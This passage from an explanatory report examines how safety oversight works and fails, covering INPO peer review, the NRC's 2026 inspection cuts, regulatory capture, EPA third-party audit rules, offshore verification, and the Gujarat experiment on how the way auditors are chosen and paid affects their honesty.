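The nuclear industry also checks itself. Its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends around two weeks at each site. The team compares the plant with the industry's best practice instead of the legal minimum and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives of the other companies learn how each plant did. A poor rating also costs a plant's owner money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

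In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies took INPO seriously. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public and politicians against all of them, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. Executives whose plants did badly had to face their peers. There were few companies, and most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share embarrassing information more easily. Many of INPO's early leaders had also served in the nuclear navy and brought its strict habits with them.

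Rees also showed that peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the company about its management, and its top executives soon left. INPO had understood the plant's problems before the NRC acted, but the company changed its leadership only after the government shut the plant down.

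INPO's reviews did not prevent the hole at Davis-Besse either. Two NRC commissioners described INPO's role as complementary in their comments on the 2026 reforms. Bradley Crowell wrote that its work should not replace independent oversight by the NRC (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Matthew Marzano warned that the reforms would leave the NRC relying more on companies to find and correct their own faults (*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026). The commissioners told the staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO after an assessment due in December 2028.

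### Fewer inspection hours

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress asked the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to check the minimum number of samples instead of the usual number. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved much larger changes, which *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets out. Together with the earlier changes and others planned for security, these reduce baseline inspection by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. At a typical site with two reactors, inspection falls from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250.

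The resident inspectors stay, but their baseline work shrinks by 232 hours a year. The staff expected them to spend part of the freed time helping with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to do alone. Marzano worried that this would overextend them, and the commissioners ordered extra training.

Engineering inspections, which look for hidden design and maintenance faults, fall the most sharply. They used to take an average of 280 hours a year. King's paper proposed an annual inspection of 175 hours. The commissioners changed this to one every three years, or about 58 hours a year, according to an NRC presentation. Crowell and Marzano had argued for keeping it annual until the NRC had reviewed the effect. Citing a survey and the industry's performance, the staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem that produced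 the hole at Davis-Besse.

NRC staff proposals would cut security inspection by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The NRC currently runs mock attacks that test a plant's guards. By 2028, the companies will run these attacks and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

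Supporters of the cuts point out that plants are safer than when the system began. King's paper reported that events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the system's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Since 2015, findings above Green have averaged about 70 per cent fewer a year than before. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Douglas Weaver agreed that better performance justified less oversight. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC (2026) press release that the changes would let the agency and the industry focus on what matters most.

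Fewer findings could mean fewer faults or less effort to find them. For example, inspectors recorded unusually few Green findings in 2020 because the pandemic kept them from inspecting normally. Shutdowns are better evidence because they happen whether or not an inspector is watching, and the shutdown record makes it likely that plants have improved. But the improvement happened while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year or more. Crowell noted that the figure peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, a peak the staff's paper left out. King's paper acknowledged that the trends could not give an exact number of hours needed. The data therefore support some reduction in inspection more strongly than a reduction of 38 per cent.

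Every two years, a team of outside inspectors used to review how well each plant found and corrected its own problems. In ten years these reviews had produced no White findings, and NRC staff proposed to drop them. Crowell replied that the reviews were meant to judge, before a serious fault developed, whether the company's system worked. He argued that this mattered more than before because the NRC was also raising the threshold for recording a fault as more than minor, so some faults would now appear only in the company's own files. The commissioners kept the reviews but made them smaller and reduced them to once every three years.

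The NRC also has fewer people. Crowell told a Senate budget hearing that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). The White House proposed cutting another 196 full-time posts in 2027. Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of full staffing that year, though this was an improvement on previous years. The NRC also missed its 2025 target for residents getting experience elsewhere, which it uses as a check on their objectivity. Aird attributed this to the government shutdown late that year.

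An unnamed NRC employee told CNN that the cuts were unlikely to cause a major accident but could lead inspectors to miss things. The same report, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), quoted an NRC official who said that many of the inspections brought little safety benefit. The commissioners kept the option of adding hours back if safety declines. That would correct a gradual decline, but it would come too late for a plant that, like Davis-Besse, gives little warning.

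### The Minerals Management Service

Offshore oil is a more familiar case of capture. Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the platforms. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in a Denver office that sold oil on the government's behalf had accepted gifts from oil companies and socialised with their employees. A second report, in 2010, found that inspectors in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to a football game. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and had found no violations. According to the report, the gifts appeared to have declined sharply after the agency dismissed a supervisor in 2007.

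The 2010 report has a weaker connection to the Deepwater Horizon disaster than many readers assumed when it came out, a month after the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The investigators in Lake Charles looked at production platforms, not at this rig. Inspectors visited the rig on 1 April, less than three weeks before the explosion, and reported no violations. On the day of the accident, the crew misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. The agency's rules did not require the test or describe how to carry it out, as the presidential commission on the spill explained in *Deep Water* (2011), so an honest inspector enforcing those rules would have had no breach to report.

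The commission put more of the blame on the design of the agency, whose leaders were responsible for both making drilling safe and bringing in billions of dollars from it. Governments of both parties had encouraged this revenue. The agency also lacked the money and expertise to keep up with deep-water technology. It took less than 90 minutes to approve a late change to the plan for closing off the well. After the accident, the government moved leasing, revenue collection and safety into separate offices. This removed the conflict between the leaders' duties, whereas a ban on gifts would have changed only how inspectors behaved.

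### Nursing-home inspectors in Australia

Scandals don't show how common capture is, because people rarely investigate offices where nothing seems wrong. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied capture more systematically in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), surveying the government inspectors who checked Australian nursing homes against national standards. They asked about the inspectors' attitudes and careers to see whether capture was a single trait and who was prone to it.

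The study found three attitudes among inspectors that did not always go together: identification with the industry, sympathy with the particular difficulties that homes had in meeting the standards, and reluctance to be tough in enforcing them. For example, an inspector could feel sorry for an understaffed home and still report its failings.

Makkai and Braithwaite tested the "revolving door", the idea that inspectors go easy on an industry because they used to work in it or hope to. They found only weak support: career histories and ambitions explained little of the difference between inspectors. They concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the kind of person who becomes an inspector. If they are right, a ban on hiring from the industry would prevent little capture and deprive the agency of people who know the work.

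The study is a limited guide to reactors or oil rigs. It relied heavily on what inspectors said about themselves, and an inspector protecting a future employer had reason not to admit it. The rewards for leniency are also probably larger in the oil industry than in nursing homes. The Lake Charles inspector negotiating a job shows that the revolving door can matter in individual cases even if its average effect is small. A narrow rule against inspecting a company while seeking work there would have covered that case without keeping experienced people out.

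### Pressure from above

Pressure can also reach an agency through its managers. In August 2019, nuclear industry representatives met privately with NRC managers and asked them to halt tests of a type of electrical explosion that can start fires in plants. A manager stopped the tests the same day. The inspector general found that the managers had not documented the meeting as the rules required. The NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, incurring about $377,000 in repeated costs. The manager had shared the industry's concern about the test procedures, so the decision may have been sincere, but the public could not judge it at the time.

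The White House has a more direct influence. Nilsen reported that its budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to set on its own. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, told her that the president's orders had essentially broken the NRC's independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the situation with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, when regulators let the plant's operator largely police itself. An NRC spokesman did not comment on the loss of independence but said extensive evidence supported the inspection changes. Nieh told senators that the agency would not rubber-stamp licences.

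The president's order also sets deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for new reactors, and limits the fees the NRC can recover if it misses them, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The NRC is bringing licensing and inspection staff together in the same divisions, which it expects will improve coordination. But this could draw managers' attention away from inspection and towards licensing, where missed deadlines now cost the agency money. Crowell recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for being too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones.

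None of this proves that political pressure has changed what resident inspectors report. In September 2026, leaders of the Senate committee that oversees the NRC's budget asked the agency to explain how its reforms together affect safety and independent oversight, and to provide the formal objections its staff had filed (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Those objections could show whether managers overruled inspectors on safety. Moving residents between plants more often would not address this kind of pressure, and hiring private auditors would not remove it if the same agency still decided what to do with their reports.

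## Auditors hired by chemical plants and offshore operators

American chemical plants mostly audit themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees nearly 12,000 plants that hold large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals, such as chlorine for treating water or ammonia for refrigeration. Each must run a Risk Management Program, and most must audit it every three years. In 2017 the EPA decided to require plants that have a serious accident to hire an outside auditor for this check. It has since repealed that requirement, brought it back and proposed to repeal or narrow it again, all before any plant had to comply.

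### The plan and the three-yearly audit

The rules apply to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed substance in a process. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule in the Federal Register, describes three levels of requirements. Program 1 imposes few requirements and applies to processes that have had no accident with effects off site in the past five years and have no school, hospital or other public place within reach of the worst possible release. Program 3 imposes the most and applies mainly to higher-hazard processes in particular industries, including oil refining and chemical manufacturing. Program 2 applies to the remaining processes, which are often simpler and run by smaller businesses.

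A plant's plan covers the worst release it could have, its accident history, how it prevents releases and how it would respond to one. At a Program 3 plant, prevention includes permits for work such as welding, a safety review before new equipment starts up, and a procedure for managing changes to the process. The company sends the EPA a summary of the plan. Unlike an offshore regulator with a safety case, the EPA does not formally accept the plan, so an auditor may be the first outsider to compare the plan closely with the plant.

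Every three years, the owner of a Program 2 or 3 plant must certify that the plant complies. At least one person who knows the process must take part in the audit, but that person can be an employee. The company then writes a report, decides how to respond to each finding, records that it has fixed the faults and keeps its two most recent reports. If the relief valve in the earlier example were at a chemical plant, the person checking its test record could work for the manager who postponed the test.

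The EPA and the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, have both said that poor compliance audits made some past accidents worse. In 2016 the EPA argued that an outsider could better judge whether a plant's procedures "are adequate and being followed". It therefore wanted auditors to do part of an adequacy check as well as a compliance check.

### Adopted, repealed and adopted again

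President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in 2013, after an explosion at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The resulting rule appeared on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump took office. It required Program 2 and 3 plants to use a third-party auditor after one reportable accident. A reportable accident is a release that causes deaths, injuries or significant damage, or that forces people nearby to evacuate or shelter indoors.

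The new administration repealed this requirement in December 2019. The EPA said it no longer considered it "reasonable or practicable", according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). Plants would have had until 2021 or 2022 to comply with the main provisions.

Under President Biden, the EPA proposed in 2022 to require an outside audit after two accidents in five years, or after one at a refinery or chemical plant within a mile of another. The final rule, published in March 2024, went back to requiring an audit after a single accident at any Program 2 or 3 plant. It also let regulators order an outside audit where conditions at a plant could lead to a release, or where an earlier outside auditor had not been competent or independent enough. Plants had until 10 May 2027 to comply.

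In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and on 24 February 2026 it published two alternatives. The first would abolish the third-party requirement. The second would keep it for plants with two accidents in five years. The requirement would then start three years after the final rule and end ten years later unless the EPA acted to continue it. Both alternatives would remove the regulators' power to order an outside audit because of dangerous conditions, a criterion the EPA now considers too vague. The EPA would still require outside audits when it settles enforcement cases.

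In late 2026 this was still a proposed rule, according to the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules for the White House. Mondaq reported that the EPA expected to publish a final rule late in the year. Until it does, the 2024 rule and its May 2027 deadline still apply.

### One accident or two

The choice of trigger depends largely on how well one accident predicts another. The EPA reports that 801 plants had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, and that 522 (65 per cent) had no other within ten years. It concludes that it can't predict which plants will have a second accident and that many might gain nothing from an outside audit. A bad audit could do harm by drawing safety staff away from more serious problems.

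The same figures can support the stricter rule, because 35 per cent of those plants had another accident. Between 2014 and 2023, only 757 plants, about 6 per cent of those the EPA regulates, had at least one accident. A plant that has had one accident is therefore roughly five or six times as likely as the average plant to have one in the following decade. Part of the difference probably comes from the type of plant, since a large refinery has more that can go wrong than a small waterworks. But an agency deciding where to send a limited number of auditors needs to know where accidents are likely, whatever the reason.

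Requiring an independent audit only after a second accident would sharply reduce the number of audits, since only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. But people living near those plants would go through two accidents before an independent audit was required. The EPA gave this reason for the stricter trigger in 2024 and says it still agrees with it.

Opponents of the repeal stress repeat accidents. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) notes that at least 70 plants had more than one accident between 2016 and 2020, and that most of these had a longer history of accidents. The group argues that this pattern reveals gaps in how the plants manage safety. The EPA argued similarly in 2022 that plants with repeated accidents had apparently been unable to find the causes through their own investigations and audits.

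The EPA replies that accidents have become less common under the older rules. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). No rule required outside audits after accidents in those years, so something else must explain most of the fall. That is a fair argument against calling such audits indispensable, but it doesn't show whether they would have prevented some of the 81 accidents in 2023.

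### How independent the auditor must be

Under the 2024 rule, the company chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement most exposed to the conflict of interest described earlier. To limit that conflict, the rule requires the lead auditor to be independent of the company. It also bars everyone from the auditing firm who works on the audit from accepting employment with the company for two years after the report is delivered.

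The EPA now wants to drop this cooling-off period. It argues that one audit could bar a consultant from working at any of a large company's plants, so the best experts might refuse to do audits. It also says that the company would lose the advice of people who had just studied its plant, and that there are no data on whether the ban reduces accidents.

The ban addresses a real temptation, since a job offer, like future fees, gives an auditor a reason to keep quiet. The EPA has not proposed back-checks to replace the ban. A narrower ban could meet much of the agency's objection, and the EPA has asked for comments on shortening the period and exempting work unrelated to the audit.

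The rule is less strict about the rest of the team, which can include the company's own staff. An engineer from a sister plant may know the process better than any consultant and can explain why a pump keeps failing. But the engineer also has an employer to protect, so the audit's reliability depends heavily on whether the lead auditor inspects the pump in person.

The company has 90 days after the report is finished to decide how to respond to each finding. A senior officer must certify the response in a signed statement, and knowingly false statements can bring fines and imprisonment. According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), the company must also give the findings to its board's audit committee and, in its next plan, justify to the EPA any recommendation it rejects. The EPA would drop the duty to inform the board, arguing that directors may not be the right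 people to decide such matters and that no data show it improves compliance. But directors can approve spending that a plant manager can't, and a manager who postponed a repair has little reason to tell them.

### Cost and the supply of auditors

The EPA estimates that abolishing the outside audits would save industry about $7.5 million a year, and narrowing them would save about $1.9 million. Either amount is a small part of the proposal's total savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year. Most of the total comes from changes to a separate requirement that certain plants adopt safer technology.

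The EPA estimated in 2024 that accidents at regulated plants cause about $540 million of damage a year, a figure the Environmental Protection Network cites against the repeal. Outside audits would cover their annual cost of $7.5 million if they prevented about 1.4 per cent of that damage, or about 2.8 per cent if accidents now cause only half as much. Nobody knows whether they would prevent that much, but cost alone is a weak reason to reject them.

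Industry's worry about the supply of auditors is harder to assess. In 2016, an official small-business panel recommended that the government look further into whether there were enough auditors with the right knowledge and independence. Companies raised the same concern about the 2022 proposal, and the EPA admits that it has never had the data to settle it. If each of the 81 to 147 accidents a year led to one audit, the whole country would need about two or three audits a week. That seems manageable, though a refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid may find only a few outsiders who understand its process and have not already worked for it.

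### The missing evidence on accidents

The EPA has never shown that third-party audits reduce accidents at chemical plants. It says that audits imposed in enforcement settlements clearly helped in those cases, but that there were too few to tell which other plants should have them. In 2022 it cited other agencies' schemes and voluntary schemes run by trade associations, but it now says that none of these came with figures showing that third-party audits improved compliance more than self-audits.

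Under its second alternative, the EPA would collect such figures over ten years. It would mainly compare each plant's accidents before and after its audit, which could easily mislead. A plant gets an audit because it has just had accidents, and many plants would have fewer afterward even if the auditor did nothing. Of the 801 plants in the older data, 522 went ten years without another accident, although no general rule required an outside audit. In a before-and-after comparison, all 522 would have looked like successes.

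A fairer test would randomly choose which plants get an outside auditor after a first accident, much as an experiment in India randomly varied how pollution auditors were paid. Suppose 250 plants had outside audits and 250 audited themselves. If outside audits cut the share of plants with another accident within ten years from 35 per cent to 25 per cent, the test would have a fair chance of detecting the difference. It would take more than a decade, so the EPA would also need a quicker measure, such as the violations its inspectors found at both groups of plants.

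An auditor can learn little about the risk of a major accident, such as a burst tank, from a plant's record of workplace injuries. The Wharton Risk Center's *Third Party Inspections* summarises a study that compared chemical plants' accidents under the EPA programme with their records of occupational injury and illness. The researchers found only weak evidence that plants with good everyday safety had fewer major accidents.

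### Insurance and the pilot in Delaware and Pennsylvania

In the 1990s, the Wharton Risk Center, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, had proposed a different role for outside auditors. A plant would choose to have an audit before any accident because it would save the plant money.

*Utilizing Third-Party Inspections for Preventing Major Chemical Accidents* (Er, Kunreuther and Rosenthal, 1998) suggested combining certified outside inspectors with model safety programmes that plants could adopt. An insurer usually knows less about a plant's hazards than its operator does, and has to charge for the uncertainty. An inspector's report would let the insurer charge a safe plant less for cover. It would also signal to others that the plant was safe and reduce the cost of enforcing the rules.

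Kunreuther, McNulty and Kang (2002) argued in *Third-Party Inspection as an Alternative to Command and Control Regulation* that inspections tied to insurance would lead many companies to follow the EPA's rules voluntarily and would put pressure on the rest. Staying out of the scheme becomes riskier as more plants join, because the agency can concentrate on those that remain outside. Suppose an agency can inspect 10 of 100 plants a year, so that each has a 10 per cent chance of a visit. If 60 plants pass a private inspection and the agency inspects only the other 40, their chance rises to 25 per cent.

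This works only if a pass from a private inspector is reliable. An insurer has some reason to want an honest inspection, because it pays when a plant explodes. But policies usually have a limit, and a very large release can cause more damage than the policy covers. Insurers also compete for customers, and one with strict inspectors may lose business to one with lenient inspectors.

The Wharton researchers worked with regulators to pilot third-party inspection in Delaware and Pennsylvania. A pilot can test whether plants will admit an outside inspector and whether they find the advice useful, but it can hardly test whether inspections prevent accidents. At the national rates of 2014 and 2023, a group of 20 plants would have one reportable accident every four to seven years, so even a year or two without any would not show that the inspections worked. Plants that volunteer are also likely to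 be safer than those that refuse. The pilot therefore doesn't fill the gap in the EPA's evidence.

Underground fuel tanks offer better data on insurance because they are numerous and leak often. Some states made owners buy private insurance, while others relied on state programmes for inspection and clean-up. The R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* describes a comparison by economists including Kunreuther that found fewer leaks where private insurers were involved. However, private insurance also changed what owners paid to run a risky tank, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the inspector from the effect of the price. Insurers can also use long experience to price the risk of leaks, but they have no such experience with rare chemical disasters.

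Delaware runs its own accident-prevention programme and charges the plants an annual fee, according to *Accidental Release Prevention*, a page from the state's environment department, DNREC. The plants therefore pay for the checks but do not choose who carries them out.

### Offshore audits after Deepwater Horizon

Unlike chemical plants, offshore oil companies in the United States must have an outsider lead their regular audits even if they have not had an accident. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the government encouraged these companies to adopt a safety management system but did not require one. Such a system sets out how a company analyses hazards, maintains equipment, trains workers, manages changes and investigates accidents. A rule issued that October made these systems compulsory. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over safety from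 the Minerals Management Service, enforces the rule but does not approve each company's system in advance.

The 2010 rule let a company use either its own qualified staff or an independent third party for the audits. A 2013 revision required companies to use an accredited outside firm. The firm must supply the audit team's leader, who cannot be affiliated with the company, but the company's own employees can make up the rest of the team. The Center for Offshore Safety, which the American Petroleum Institute set up after the disaster, accredits the firms. This means an industry body decides which firms can audit the industry, although it needs BSEE's recognition to do so.

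The first audit takes place within two years of the system's start, and later audits follow at least every three years. At least 30 days before each audit, the company sends BSEE a plan naming the facilities the team will visit, and BSEE can change the list. The industry standard on which the rule is based calls for visits to at least 15 per cent of a company's facilities. A company with 20 platforms could therefore have three visited, and the team would find an overdue valve test on any of the other 17 only if it appeared in the records they read onshore.

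Suppose the team finds the overdue test. The company has 60 days from the end of the audit to send BSEE the findings and a corrective action plan, which gives the name and job title of the person responsible for each repair. BSEE tells the company if the schedule is too slow or the plan wouldn't solve the problem. It can later check that the company did the work and, if it has doubts, order another audit at the company's expense.

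BSEE receives every audit report, while under the EPA's 2024 rule a chemical company mostly keeps its own reports and explains to the EPA only why it rejected any recommendations. But the offshore company still chooses and pays the auditor, so BSEE needs back-checks to catch faults left out of the report.

### The National Academies' preference for internal teams

BSEE's predecessor had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, how a regulator should judge whether these systems work. In its 2012 response, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, their committee warned against treating safety management as a checklist, because a company can have every required document and still run a dangerous platform.

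The committee recommended that the regulator combine inspections, audits by both companies and the regulator, performance indicators and a confidential way for workers to report problems. The regulator would carry out its own full or partial audits when an accident, an inspection or a company's audit report gave it a reason to. An inspector who watches a crew test a valve can check whether they understand the procedure as well as whether they have it in writing.

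The committee preferred to have the companies' own audits led by a truly independent internal team rather than an outside one. An internal team knows the company's equipment and habits, and it can apply what it learns on one platform to the others. A company may also take more interest in an audit it regards as its own than in one it has bought to satisfy a regulator. But the case for an internal team depends on its being truly independent. A team that reports to the chief executive may be free to criticise a platform manager, but it is less free to criticise the chief executive's budget.

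The following year, BSEE chose to have outsiders lead audit teams that can include company employees. This compromise keeps some of the inside knowledge and resembles the team the EPA allows at chemical plants.

No good outcome data exist to decide between the two views. The rule changed for all offshore companies in American waters at about the same time, which left no companies under the old arrangement to compare them with. Safety also changed for other reasons after 2010, including new rules for wells and blowout preventers, and disasters on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are too rare to show a trend. Audit reports can show how many faults the teams found and how quickly companies fixed them, but the number of faults found could rise because platforms got worse or because auditors got better at finding them.

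### Verification in British waters

Britain gives its outside checkers a narrower job. Under the 2015 safety case regulations, the company must list the platform's safety-critical elements, meaning the parts whose failure could cause a major accident and those meant to prevent or limit one. The list would include the relief valve, gas detectors, fire pumps and lifeboats. An independent and competent verifier comments on the list and then examines the equipment under a written scheme.

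The scheme might have the verifier read the valve's test records every year and watch one test in person. The verifier checks whether the valve is suitable for its job and still in good condition. If the valve opened at too high a pressure, the verifier would report this to the company, which must keep a record of the finding and its response. The verifier can also record a reservation about the list or the scheme, for example if the company has left a critical valve off the list.

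Before 1996, bodies such as Lloyd's Register acted as delegated checkers, issuing certificates of fitness for platforms on the government's behalf. The move to safety cases after Piper Alpha gave the companies more of the responsibility. The verifier now works for the company and has no power to license or close a platform. British law lets the verifier be an employee, as long as they are independent enough of the managers responsible for the equipment to stay objective. This is the kind of independent internal checker that the National Academies preferred.

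Government inspectors still visit. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, can read the verifier's reports, examine the same equipment and stop dangerous work. If an inspector tests a valve that the verifier passed a month earlier, the test checks the verifier's work as well as the platform.

In a campaign between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive's inspectors examined maintenance on nearly 100 offshore installations and found that companies varied widely in how well they looked after safety-critical equipment. The verification scheme had been in force for several years by then, so it had not been enough to keep standards uniformly high, and the government needed its own inspectors to find that out. The campaign couldn't show how much worse the equipment would have been without verifiers, because the law required every installation to have one.

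## How choosing and paying the auditor changes the findings

Economists have run an experiment to see whether factories get different pollution reports from auditors they did not choose. Nobody has run a similar experiment on safety audits of chemical plants or oil platforms. Pollution suits such an experiment because a second person can measure the same chimney a few days later and check whether the first auditor reported truthfully.

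### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced private pollution audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

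Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year experiment that they ran with the board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants hiring their own auditors and put 233 into a reformed system, which differed in four ways:

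- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

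Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took back-check readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Nobody had warned those auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups at that point. The last two rows cover dust in boiler smoke, and "just under the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of it.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
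| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants tended to invent readings slightly below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut false passes by about 80 per cent, from roughly two-thirds of the readings that broke the limit to about one in seven.

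Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives, not from the reform attracting more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was lower in the reformed group by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For organic waste in water that a plant discharges without further treatment, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191. The legal limit is 30, so a plant could cut its pollution by that much and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

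Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. A slightly dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real.

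Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the reform did not clearly change that share. Even if auditors are honest, the regulator has to follow up with these plants itself.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Each plant in the reformed group got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If the plant still chose its auditor, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some back-checks. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass part of it back to the plant.

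When auditors in the reformed group began earning a bonus for accuracy in the second year, the pollution levels they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise in the other group. This suggests the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that auditors at the ordinary plants became more accurate after a recent back-check.

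The package also fits the truth-telling condition for auditors (b × L > F), because random assignment and pooled fees nearly eliminate F, back-checks supply b, and accuracy pay adds to L. An auditor who dropped from the best-paid group to the worst lost only 17,500 rupees an audit, about $350. That may have been enough because auditors no longer gained anything from a lenient report, except possibly a bribe.

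In January 2015 the board changed its rules for the whole state. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the research, the new rules assign auditors at random and have someone double-check their work. 3ie does not mention pooled fees or pay for accuracy, and the experiment can't show how well random assignment and double-checking work without them.

### Who pays for factory audits

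In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a well-known standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows that broke the same standard. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) mentions this fire as a reason to study why factory auditors miss or leave out violations.

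The researchers analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers followed the codes of conduct of the brands they supplied, on matters such as child labour, pay and fire exits. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as industry or location, could not distort the results.

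The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams found about one more violation for every seven extra training courses their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-male teams found fewer violations than teams that included women.

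The effect of payment looks tiny compared with the two-thirds of violations that auditors hid in Gujarat. One likely reason is that whoever pays the auditor usually also chooses it, but in the supplier study the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid could not easily look for a more lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. But the auditing company in that study was also a large international firm with brands to please, and the Gujarat market was full of cut-price audits, so the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

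Short and colleagues also had no back-checks, so they could see that one audit found fewer violations than another but not how many either had missed. Auditors paid by the brands may also have missed many. Who paid was not assigned at random, so brands might have asked suppliers to pay when they expected a clean result, although managers at the auditing company said brands did not decide this way.

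### More auditors, more leniency

A regulator that relies on private auditors usually wants many of them, to keep prices down and make it easier to expel bad ones. Car emissions testing shows a drawback of having many. In New York State, private garages test cars at a price the state sets, about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most of these garages also repair cars, and the repairs are worth far more than the test. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost its owner an estimated $2,200 a year.

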